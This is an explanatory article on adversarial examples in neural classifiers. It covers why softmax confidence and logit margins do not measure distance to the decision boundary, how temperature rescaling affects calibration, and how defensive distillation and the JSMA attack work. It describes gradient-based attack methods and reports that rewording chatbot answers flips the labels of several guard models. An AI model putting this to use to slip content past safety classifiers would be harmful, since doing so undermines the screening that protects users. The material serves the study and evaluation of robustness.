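# Logit margins, input-space margins and the lesson of defensive distillation

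## Logits, confidence and distance to the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which also return a number between 0 and 1 that people commonly read as the network's confidence in its label. Security against tampering depends instead on how much an attacker would have to change the photograph to change the label. Whether these two quantities move together became a practical question in machine-learning security when researchers proposed a defence called defensive distillation, which made networks look much harder to fool than they were, and others soon broke it.

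### From an input to a probability

A greyscale image is represented as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel. From x, the network computes a raw score for each of K classes, written z₁(x), …, z_K(x). These scores are called logits. A logit can be any real number and has no natural unit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit.

Raw scores are awkward to interpret, so the last layer of the network turns them into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

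pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

The softmax divides every logit by a positive number T, called the temperature, then exponentiates the results to make them positive and divides by their total so that they add up to 1. In ordinary use T equals 1 and is usually omitted. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trains a small network on the probabilities that a large one produces at a high temperature, then sets the small network's temperature back to 1 for use.

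Suppose a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and foxes gives one picture the logits 8, 3 and 1.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 0.992 | 0.475 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.007 | 0.288 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.001 | 0.236 |

The answer is "cat" in both columns, because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change which one is largest. But the three probabilities lie much closer together at T = 10, and a still higher temperature would push each towards one third.

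Confidence means the softmax probability of the predicted class. Here, the same network's confidence on the same picture is 99.2% at T = 1 and 47.5% at T = 10. Softmax does not guarantee that a network is right 99 times out of 100 when its confidence is 99%.

### Cross-entropy and two kinds of gradient

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong the network is. For a picture with a known label, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss at T = 1 is −ln 0.992, or about 0.008. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.0067, or about 5. Training calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many pictures.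 Finite logits never bring the loss to exactly zero, so even on a picture that the network already gets right, training can still lower the loss slightly by pushing the correct logit further above the rest. The target can also be a list of probabilities q₁, …, q_K, called a soft label, instead of a single correct class. The loss is then −(q₁ ln p₁ + … + q_K ln p_K), which is smallest when the network's probabilities match the target.

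The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The same method, with the weights held fixed, gives the gradient with respect to the input, which lists how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. An attacker can use this gradient to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken to push the network towards a wrong answer.

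The simplest attack that uses the gradient is the fast gradient sign method. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry to shift every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction, all in one step. An iterative version takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Both attacks need a gradient that carries usable information.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

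An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that image classifiers are vulnerable to such inputs. In their most extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. With 8-bit colour, that is one brightness step out of 255, which a person would not notice.

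An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

"Slightly" needs a definition, and the literature mostly uses three. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixels.

- The L0 norm of δ is the number of pixels that change at all.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up, take the square root.
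- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms can disagree about which of two changes to an image is larger. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 norm of 784, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1. Switching one pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three, so it is the smaller change in L0 and L2 but ten times larger in L-infinity. A distance to misclassification therefore means little unless the norm is stated. Carlini and Wagner also note that no such metric perfectly matches what people see as similar. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the whole norm-bounded setting "highly limited" as a picture of real threats, but they defend it because it is well defined and because a network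 that fails even there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### The two margins

The logit margin of an input is its largest logit minus its second largest. If ŷ is the predicted class,

m(x) = z_ŷ(x) − max over j ≠ ŷ of z_j(x).

For the cat picture, the margin is 8 − 3 = 5. Defined this way, the margin is never negative, and it is zero exactly when two classes tie for the highest logit. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) also measures the margin from the predicted class, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) measures it from the true class, which makes the margin of a misclassified input negative.

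At T = 1, the logit margin and the confidence carry nearly the same information. The margin equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. In the table, for example, ln(0.9924 / 0.0067) ≈ 5. With K classes and a margin of m, the confidence must lie between 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ) and 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). For three classes and a margin of 5, that range is 98.7% to 99.3%.

The input-space margin is a distance between inputs. First, the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes it, for networks with smooth activation functions and two classes, as a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space (as a line is to a plane). With more classes it consists of all the pieces of surface that separate one class's region from another's. The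 input-space margin of x is the size of the smallest change that takes x across:

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the predicted class of x + δ differs from the predicted class of x,

with the norm ‖·‖ stated. (Strictly it is an infimum, since the label may flip only just beyond the boundary.) In practice attackers also require x + δ to remain a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Evaluators often measure from the true label instead of the predicted one, so a picture that the network gets wrong has a distance of zero. This affects averages over a test set, but the two conventions agree for any correctly classified picture.

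The logit margin is a difference between scores, and the input-space margin is the amount of pixel change needed to reach the decision boundary. No fixed factor converts one into the other, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes the logit margin without moving the boundary.

### Why one is cheap and the other is not

Computing a logit margin takes one forward pass on x and a subtraction. Computing the input-space margin involves a search over every possible change to x, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

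For a linear classifier, that search has a closed-form answer. Deep networks are harder because they have nonlinear functions between their layers. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged (on) and replaces a negative one with zero (off). The network is linear for any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft that had 300 ReLUs each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm checks far fewer cases because it splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when necessary. They also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as networks grow, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

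Even approximating this distance is hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest adversarial change in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), where n is the number of neurons.

These theorems describe the worst case, and the distance can be easy to compute for individual inputs. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives a condition under which the exact distance can be found with little computation. If x is closer to the decision boundary of its own linear piece than to the edge of that piece, the distance to that boundary is the exact distance. Many inputs are near the edge of their piece, where the condition fails.

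*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports a test on six convolutional networks for small images, all trained specifically for provable robustness. For each of 10,000 test images per network, a leading verification program had up to 1,000 seconds to decide whether any change within a set L-infinity radius could alter the label. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, about 5%, and on more than 14% for the worst network. This is real progress since 2017, but the networks are tiny by current standards. Each check also determines only whether the margin exceeds one chosen radius, so finding the margin itself takes a series of checks.

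### What an attack can and cannot establish

Computing the input-space margin exactly is mostly infeasible, so researchers run attacks instead. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the margin. If an attack finds an altered picture x′ that gets a different label and lies at distance 0.05 from x, the margin is at most 0.05. It could be much smaller, because a better attack might find a closer picture.

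Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how loose the bound can be. They trained a network small enough for exact methods, with 24 neurons in each layer and 97% accuracy on MNIST digits. They took ten images, tried to turn each into each of the nine other digits with a strong iterative attack, and then used Reluplex, an exact method, to look for the true minimum distance. In the L-infinity norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. On those, the attack's average distance was 0.042 against a true average of 0.038, and Reluplex improved on the attack by about 12% on average. The attack was close on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. The attack had followed the gradient into a local minimum, where every small step looks worse although a better solution exists elsewhere, and starting from random nearby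 points did not help much. The size of the gap is unknown for the cases Reluplex could not finish, which had larger distances on average.

A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because it may mean either that no adversarial example exists within the radius or that the attack looked in the wrong places, and the failure alone isn't enough to determine which. Some defences distort the gradients that the attack follows, which can stall the search without shrinking the set of adversarial inputs. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack by modifying the defended network so that it is vulnerable by construction, then running the same attack again. If the attack finds no adversarial examples in the modified network, it is too weak to support any claim about the original.

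The same problem affects the standard summary score, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given perturbation size. Weak attacks inflate this score. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score from the standard suite of attacks may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the suite offers no way to tell which.

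A proof can establish a lower bound on the margin by guaranteeing that no input change below a certain size alters the label. The true margin lies between this certified bound and the size of the smallest successful attack found. On small networks, Weng and colleagues computed certified bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact values, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### The tempting inference

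Finding an input's exact distance to the decision boundary takes a lot of computation, while the network's confidence comes with its prediction. It is therefore natural to use confidence as a proxy for distance, assuming that an input classified with high confidence must be far from the boundary.

The distance from a picture to the decision boundary depends on its logit margin and on how fast that margin falls as the pixels change. The top two logits are equal on the boundary, so an attacker has to bring the cat picture's margin of 5 down to 0. This is why a larger margin seems to mean a greater distance. If the margin can fall by at most 1 for each unit of L2 distance, the boundary is at least 5 units away, which is an enormous change to a 28-by-28 image. If it falls by 100 per unit along some direction, the boundary is 0.05 away and the altered picture looks identical to the original. The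 softmax confidence is 99.2% in both cases.

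## Why rescaling the logits changes confidence but not distance

The scale of the logits partly determines how fast the logit margin falls as an input moves toward the decision boundary, but it doesn't affect which class the network predicts. Two networks can therefore have the same decision boundary and give every image the same label, yet differ greatly in confidence.

### The rescaling argument

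We can multiply all of any classifier's logits by the same positive number a on every input. In a neural network, this only requires multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by a, because that layer computes each logit as a weighted sum plus a constant.

1. Every input keeps its predicted class, because the largest logit remains the largest.
2. The input-space margin depends on the predicted classes and on the norm, and on nothing else. Every input therefore keeps its input-space margin, in whatever norm one chooses.
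3. The logit margin grows from m to am.
4. The earlier limits on the confidence still apply, with am in place of m. If m is positive, both tend to 1 as a grows. As a shrinks towards zero, the confidence falls towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

For the cat picture with logits 8, 3 and 1, a = 10 raises the margin from 5 to 50 and brings the confidence to within about 2 × 10⁻²² of 1. Choosing a = 0.1 is the same as setting the temperature to 10, which lowered the confidence to 47.5%. The closest picture that the network would label "dog" or "fox" is the same for every value of a.

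Therefore, no absolute logit margin can guarantee a minimum distance for every classifier. For example, a rule might state that a logit margin of at least 20 guarantees an L2 distance of at least 0.5. If a network has an input with a margin of 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, multiplying the logits by 40 raises the margin to 20 but leaves the distance at 0.01, so the rule fails. Changing the numbers in the rule only changes the multiplier needed, and a rule based on 99.99% confidence instead of a margin fails in the same way. Such a rule can hold only for classifiers whose scale is constrained, such as networks built with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

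### A worked example with a straight boundary

Consider a classifier with two classes whose input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Let its score difference, the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, be

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂.

The decision boundary is the line where g is zero. At the point x = (0.12, 0.16), g equals 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the network predicts class A with a logit margin of 1 and a confidence of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

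The shortest way for an attacker to reach the boundary is to move in the direction in which g falls fastest, directly opposite the coefficient vector (3, 4). This vector has L2 length √(9 + 16) = 5, so g falls by 5 for each unit of movement. Since g has to fall by 1, the attacker moves a distance of 1/5 = 0.2 and ends up at (0, 0).

Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the score difference to 300x₁ + 400x₂, and its value at x becomes 100. The coefficient vector now has length 500, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is still 100/500 = 0.2.

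| Multiplier a | Logit margin | Fall in g per unit of L2 movement | L2 distance to the boundary | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5025 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 | 0.2 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The same perturbations fool all three classifiers, although a reader who saw only the last column would rank them from fragile to nearly invulnerable.

Other norms give a different distance, but the scale factor still cancels. If the attacker may change each number by at most t (the L-infinity norm), the best move lowers both by t, which reduces g by (3 + 4)t = 7t. The distance is then 1/7, or about 0.14. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes it 100/700, which is the same.

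### The missing factor

In the straight-line example, the distance equals the logit margin divided by the steepness of the score difference. For a general network, the steepness varies across the input space, so the equality becomes an inequality.

Let ŷ be the predicted class at x and let gⱼ(x) = z_ŷ(x) − zⱼ(x) be its lead over some other class j. Let Lⱼ be the Lipschitz constant of gⱼ, the largest rate at which gⱼ can change per unit change of the input. Then for any change δ,

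|gⱼ(x + δ) − gⱼ(x)| ≤ Lⱼ‖δ‖.

If the change δ makes class j catch up, gⱼ has fallen from gⱼ(x) to zero or below. The left-hand side is then at least gⱼ(x), which gives ‖δ‖ ≥ gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ. An attacker who will accept any wrong label picks whichever class is easiest, so

d(x) ≥ the smallest value of gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ over all j ≠ ŷ.

If L is at least as large as every Lⱼ, this simplifies to d(x) ≥ m(x) / L. Multiplying the logits by a factor a multiplies each gⱼ and each Lⱼ by a, so a cancels in the bound.

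Specialists have known this inequality for years. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, states a version for general norms and cites similar results from 2014 to 2018. People can miss a factor of √2 when applying it. If L bounds how fast the whole logit vector changes in L2 norm, the difference between two logits can change at a rate of up to √2 L, so the guaranteed L2 distance is m(x) / (√2 L).

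The bound can be weak because L is a single constant for the whole input space, so it has to cover the function's steepest part even if the function is nearly flat elsewhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observed that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. Its global constant would reflect only the transitions, so the bound would be poor nearly everywhere else. Their theorem therefore uses only the steepness near x.

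If Kⱼ is the size of the largest gradient of gⱼ within distance R of x, then a change δ that stays within R can lower gⱼ by at most Kⱼ‖δ‖, because the fall in gⱼ is the slope accumulated along the straight path from x to x + δ. Such a change cannot bring class j level if ‖δ‖ is smaller than gⱼ(x)/Kⱼ. The gradients beyond R are unknown, so the guaranteed distance for class j is the smaller of this ratio and R. The overall guarantee is the smallest of these distances over all the other classes, and R is chosen to make it as large as possible. The gradient is measured in the norm that matches the attacker's: L2 for L2 changes, and the sum of absolute values for L-infinity changes, as with the 3 + 4 above.

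For a linear classifier the guarantee is exact. For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko compared this local guarantee with the one from a global constant on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The global guarantee certified on average between 13% and 69% of the distance that the local one did, depending on how they trained the network. They expected this gap to make global constants useless for deep networks.

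Their proof needs the score difference to have a continuous gradient. A ReLU network doesn't meet this condition, because its gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives the same ratio using only Lipschitz continuity, so the result also holds for ReLU networks.

Even the local bound can fall far short of the true distance. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains that a tight Lipschitz constant is hard to obtain, and that the constant describes a worst case that may never occur along any path an attacker would use. The usual shortcut, multiplying the layers' constants together, overstates the steepness unless all the layers are at their steepest in the same direction at once. A small certified distance can therefore come from a fragile input or from a crude estimate of L.

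### The first-order estimate

A cheaper alternative gives up the guarantee. Replace each gⱼ by the straight-line function that matches its value and gradient at x, and compute the distance as if the network really were linear:

d(x) ≈ the smallest value of gⱼ(x) / ‖∇gⱼ(x)‖ over all j ≠ ŷ,

where ∇gⱼ(x) is the gradient of the lead over class j with respect to the input. Here too a cancels, because the gradient of a·gⱼ is a times the gradient of gⱼ.

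*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turns this estimate into an attack. At the current point, the attack computes the ratio for every other class and picks the class with the smallest. It then takes the step that would reach that class's boundary if the network were linear. Because a real network curves, the step usually lands somewhere else, so the attack repeats the calculation from there until the label changes. Finally, it enlarges the total change by 2% to push the picture across the boundary.

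Each step equals the gradient multiplied by gⱼ and divided by the gradient's squared length. When the logits grow a-fold, the numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of a², so an attack run on the logits takes exactly the same path on the original network and the rescaled one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the average size of the change their method made as a fraction of the picture's L2 norm. It was 0.2 for a small convolutional network on MNIST, 0.023 for a larger one on CIFAR-10, and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes. Changes from the fast gradient sign method were about five times larger on the first two networks and about 25 times larger on GoogLeNet. Their figures are upper bounds on the average smallest change needed to fool each network, because their method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the closest misclassified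 picture.

The first-order estimate of distance, which divides the logit margin by the size of its gradient, can be far too large or far too small. Suppose the input is one number x, and the score difference rises steadily from 0 to 5 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, then continues to rise at a rate of 0.01. At x = 0.2 the logit margin is 5.001 and the true distance to the decision boundary is 0.2. The gradient there is only 0.01, so the first-order estimate is about 500. The Lipschitz constant is 50, the slope of the steep part, and dividing the margin by it gives a guaranteed distance of about 0.1. Rescaling the logits changes neither result, but only the Lipschitz one is guaranteed not to exceed the true distance.

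### Ranking inputs within one network

Rescaling multiplies the logit margins of all inputs by the same a, so it keeps them in the same order. Even within a single network, though, the input with the larger logit margin is not always further from the boundary, for a reason unrelated to the overall scale.

Suppose again that the input is one number, and that the score difference between classes A and B is 50x when x is positive and 2x when x is negative. A network with two ReLUs computes this function exactly, and its boundary is at x = 0.

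| Input | Predicted class | Logit margin | Confidence | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | A | 5 | 99.3% | 0.1 |
| x = −1 | B | 2 | 88.1% | 1 |

The network is more confident about the input that lies ten times closer to the boundary. Multiplying the logits by any positive a doesn't change this, because the margins become 5a and 2a. To recover the distances, 0.1 and 1, we have to divide each margin by its own local slope, which is 50 for the closer input and 2 for the other.

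Even when two inputs have the same label, the one with the larger logit margin can be closer to the decision boundary. Suppose the score difference is the smaller of 50x and 2(10 − x). Class A then occupies the interval from 0 to 10, and the score difference rises steeply from the left edge and falls gently towards the right edge. At x = 0.1 the margin is 5 and the distance to the boundary is 0.1, while at x = 9 the margin is 2 and the distance is 1.

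With three or more classes, the logit margin may not refer to the nearest boundary. In the cat picture, dog trails by 5 and fox by 7. If the cat's lead over dog has a gradient of length 50 and its lead over fox has a gradient of length 140, then to first order the dog boundary is 0.1 away and the fox boundary is 0.05 away. The nearest boundary is with the third-place class, which the logit margin ignores. This is why the DeepFool attack compares the ratio of lead to gradient length for all the classes instead of always moving toward the runner-up.

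Rescaling the logits can reverse which of two inputs has the higher confidence, though it can't reverse which has the larger logit margin. Suppose input P has logits 2, 0 and −20 and input Q has logits 2.2, 0 and 0. P has the higher confidence, 88% against 82%, because Q has two rival classes close behind. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves both inputs at the same distance from the decision boundary, but it raises both confidences to almost 1 and makes Q's the higher. At that scale, the order depends on the lead over the nearest rival, and the number of rivals hardly matters.

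A known Lipschitz constant does not rule out such reversals. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, it only caps each input's logit margin at L times the input's distance from the boundary, and a distant input's margin can be far below its cap. In the table above, L is 50, so x = 0.1 has a cap of 5 and reaches it, while x = −1 has a cap of 50 but a margin of 2. Whether real networks rank inputs correctly has to be measured. Among the adversarially trained networks they measured, two had rank correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43 between logit margin and estimated distance, where 1 means identical order. Most came much closer to identical order, a property they call margin consistency.

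### Do trained networks really differ in scale?

The rescaling argument applies to real networks because the size of their logits depends on how they were trained, starting with the loss. Nobody multiplies a finished network's last layer by 100, and if training gave all networks logits of roughly the same size, the freedom to rescale would be a mathematical curiosity.

Suppose a training picture has two possible labels and the logit of the correct one is larger by m. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.31 for m = 1, 0.0067 for m = 5, and 0.000045 for m = 10. Hein and Andriushchenko write the loss for many classes in the same form, as the logarithm of 1 plus a sum of terms, one for each incorrect class, that shrink as the correct class's lead over that class grows.

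With two classes, multiplying the logits by a factor a > 1 lowers the loss on correctly classified pictures and raises it on misclassified ones. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures and the two logits differ by exactly 1 on each. If the network gets 990 right, the total loss is lowest at a = ln(990/10), or about 4.6, where the confidence is 99%. If it gets 999 right, the best a is ln 999, or about 6.9. If it gets all 1,000 right, there is no best value, because every increase in a lowers the loss on every picture. A network that classifies its whole training set correctly can therefore keep reducing its loss indefinitely by enlarging its logits, without changing any decision.

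How much the logits grow in practice depends on when training stops and on what limits the weights. In a deep network, a modest increase in the weights can make the logits much larger. With ten ReLU layers and no bias terms, for example, multiplying every weight by 1.58 multiplies the logits by 1.58¹⁰, or roughly 100. A penalty on the size of the weights counteracts this growth, as does the penalty Hein and Andriushchenko proposed, the average squared gradient of the differences between logits at the training points. Their penalty grows with a², so at some point it outweighs the reduction in loss from larger logits.

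Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed the effect in the image classifiers of the time. They studied calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Their main measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an error of 4.85%. A 110-layer network had an error of 16.53%, mostly because its confidence was well above its accuracy.

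Guo and colleagues argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training lowers the loss by raising confidence. In their experiments, wider and deeper networks were worse calibrated. So were networks trained with batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range during training, and networks trained with less weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Extra weight decay kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments could not establish causes.

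The scale of a network's logits can change separately from its decisions. Late in the training of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, its probabilities got worse and the loss on unseen images began to overfit, while the share of those images it mislabeled fell from 29% to 27%.

### Temperature scaling after training

Guo and colleagues recommended fixing this by deliberately rescaling the logits after training. They divide all logits by a single temperature T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy loss on pictures the network did not train on. The network makes mistakes on such pictures, so the best scale is finite, as in the example with 990 correct answers. Finding T takes a fraction of a second.

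The calibration error fell from 16.53% to 1.26% for the 110-layer network and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. When Guo and colleagues allowed a separate multiplier for each class, the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal, so most of the error in those networks' confidence came from one wrong overall scale. This is the best evidence against the sceptic's objection. Ordinary training had left the networks with logits too large for their accuracy, and each network needed its own correction.

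Rescaling changed no input's label, so accuracy and every picture's distance to the boundary stayed exactly the same. A user who compared the 110-layer network before and after rescaling would see much lower confidence on the same pictures, but an attacker would need exactly the same pixel changes to fool either version. Good calibration is useful for judging how often the label is right on ordinary inputs, but it gives no information about the nearest adversarial input.

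Measurements outside image classification support the same point. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which screen a chatbot's answers by giving each a probability of being safe and labeling it safe at 0.5 or above. They reworded each answer without changing its meaning and recorded a label flip if any rewording received the opposite label. No norm measures the distance between two sentences, but the rescaling argument does not need one, because it applies to each altered input separately.

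With two labels, the probability of "safe" is at least 0.5 exactly when the logit of "safe" minus the logit of "unsafe" is at least zero. Temperature scaling divides this difference by a positive T, which cannot change its sign, so it can neither create nor remove a label flip. Pinneri and Louizos checked this on six open guard models. For the larger version of Google's ShieldGemma, 59.38% of the answers originally labelled unsafe and 1.09% of those labelled safe had at least one flip, both before and after temperature scaling. The figures for the other five models were also unchanged.

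In the same data, the flip rate of that ShieldGemma model among answers with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 dropped from 50% to about 3% after temperature scaling, although the model was no steadier. Its fitted temperature was 5, so an answer needed an original probability of about 0.996 to stay above 0.75. Scaling therefore moved many answers that the model had rated confidently safe, and that rarely flipped, into the middle bin, which lowered the bin's flip rate. Pinneri and Louizos give this explanation in their appendix, although their main text describes temperature scaling as improving consistency. Reporting robustness separately for each confidence level can mislead in the same way.

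The fitted temperatures also show how much logit scale can vary between products that do the same job. IBM's two Granite Guardian models needed temperatures of 1.13 and 0.96, so their logits were already at about the right scale. The two LLaMA Guard models and the two ShieldGemma models all came out at 5, the highest value the fit reached. Part of that difference reflects accuracy, because ShieldGemma got fewer than half of the test answers right, and a network that is often wrong needs a high temperature whatever the size of its logits.

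The invariance holds only for decisions that compare logits with one another. Suppose an operator blocks every answer with a probability below 0.9. An answer at 0.95 passes, but at T = 5 its probability falls to 0.64 and the operator blocks it. Rescaling has therefore moved the decision boundary and changed the distances to it. The same happens in a system that sends low-confidence pictures to a human reviewer, if its cutoff is a fixed probability.

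The sceptic's objection is partly right, because two networks that share an architecture, training data and settings may have scales close enough for a comparison of their logit margins to be meaningful. But someone would have to check this for the networks in question, and it is least likely to hold when one of them was trained with a new defence, which is when the comparison matters most. A defence may move the boundary away from the inputs, enlarge the logits, or do some of both, and larger logit margins alone can't distinguish these cases. Training at a high temperature and then using the network at T = 1 enlarges the logits directly. To produce the same probabilities at T = 100 as at T = 1, the logits have to be a hundred times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1.

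## Defensive distillation: the procedure, the argument and the reported results

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained at a high temperature, aiming for a network whose output changes slowly around each input, so that an attacker would have to alter a picture more before the label flipped. They were not trying to enlarge the logits. On handwritten digits, the success rate of a leading attack fell from about 96% to under 0.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

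### From compression to defence

Ordinary distillation compresses a large network into a small one. Engineers raise the large network's temperature only after training it, to get probabilities from which the small network can learn.

The probabilities of the wrong classes hold the useful information. In an example from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a network gives one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at temperature 1 they are too small to have much effect on the cross-entropy loss. Raising the temperature increases them enough to affect the loss.

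Papernot and colleagues changed this recipe in two ways. Their two networks have the same architecture, because the aim is resistance to attack, and they raise the temperature while the original network is still learning instead of waiting until it has finished. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on pictures with their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
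2. Run the teacher on the same pictures, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture, the student, on the same pictures with the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new pictures.

The defender discards the teacher. The method requires one extra round of training but does not change the architecture or slow prediction. It also needs no adversarial examples, so the defender does not have to guess which attack will be used.

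### Why soft labels were supposed to help

Suppose a 7 is so badly written that it resembles a 1. Training on the correct label pushes the network towards a probability of 1 for "seven" and 0 for every other digit. If the teacher instead gives the picture 0.6 for "seven" and 0.4 for "one", the student learns that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected this to stop the student from fitting individual training pictures too closely, and so to help it classify new pictures, including adversarial ones. They supported this idea with a theorem about stable learning rules, but acknowledged that they had not proved that distillation makes a network generalise better.

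Papernot et al. also acknowledged that perfect training would reproduce the teacher, so the second round would gain nothing. The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, and a student with the same architecture can match them exactly. They attributed the improvement they saw to imperfect training, which uses a finite set of images and finds only approximate solutions.

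### The Jacobian argument

The more specific argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of numbers that lists how fast each output probability changes with each pixel. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that large entries help an attacker, since a small change in the input then causes a large change in the output. They differentiated the softmax at temperature T. Rewritten in terms of the probabilities p₁, …, p_K at that temperature, their result is

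∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · [p₁(∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂z₁/∂xⱼ) + … + p_K(∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂z_K/∂xⱼ)].

Here xⱼ is one pixel and the z's are the logits. The derivative has a factor of 1/T, and the softmax also divides the logits by T when it computes the probabilities. They concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian, so a network is less sensitive to its input while it trains at a high temperature.

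But the defended network runs at temperature 1, where the factor 1/T no longer reduces its sensitivity. They answered that returning to T = 1 changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes. They wrote that the lower sensitivity is "encoded in the weights during training" and so persists at test time. They presented this as an intuition that agreed with their experiments and said that "further formal analysis is needed".

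### The attack they used

They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had introduced the same year in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA is a targeted attack designed for a small L0 norm, so it changes few pixels, but it changes each of them as much as possible.

1. Compute how fast each class's output changes with each pixel.
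2. For every pair of pixels, add the two rates for the target class and call the sum α. Add the rates for all the other classes and call that sum β. Keep the pair only if α is positive and β is negative, so that brightening both pixels raises the target and lowers the rest in total.
3. Among the remaining pairs, pick the one with the largest value of −αβ and set both pixels to full brightness.
4. Repeat with the altered picture until the network outputs the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a cap.

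The attack works on pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. For example, a pixel with rates of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the rest doesn't qualify alone, and neither does one with −0.5 and −6, but their sums, α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, meet both conditions. The search is greedy, so it takes the best pair at each step and never undoes an earlier choice.

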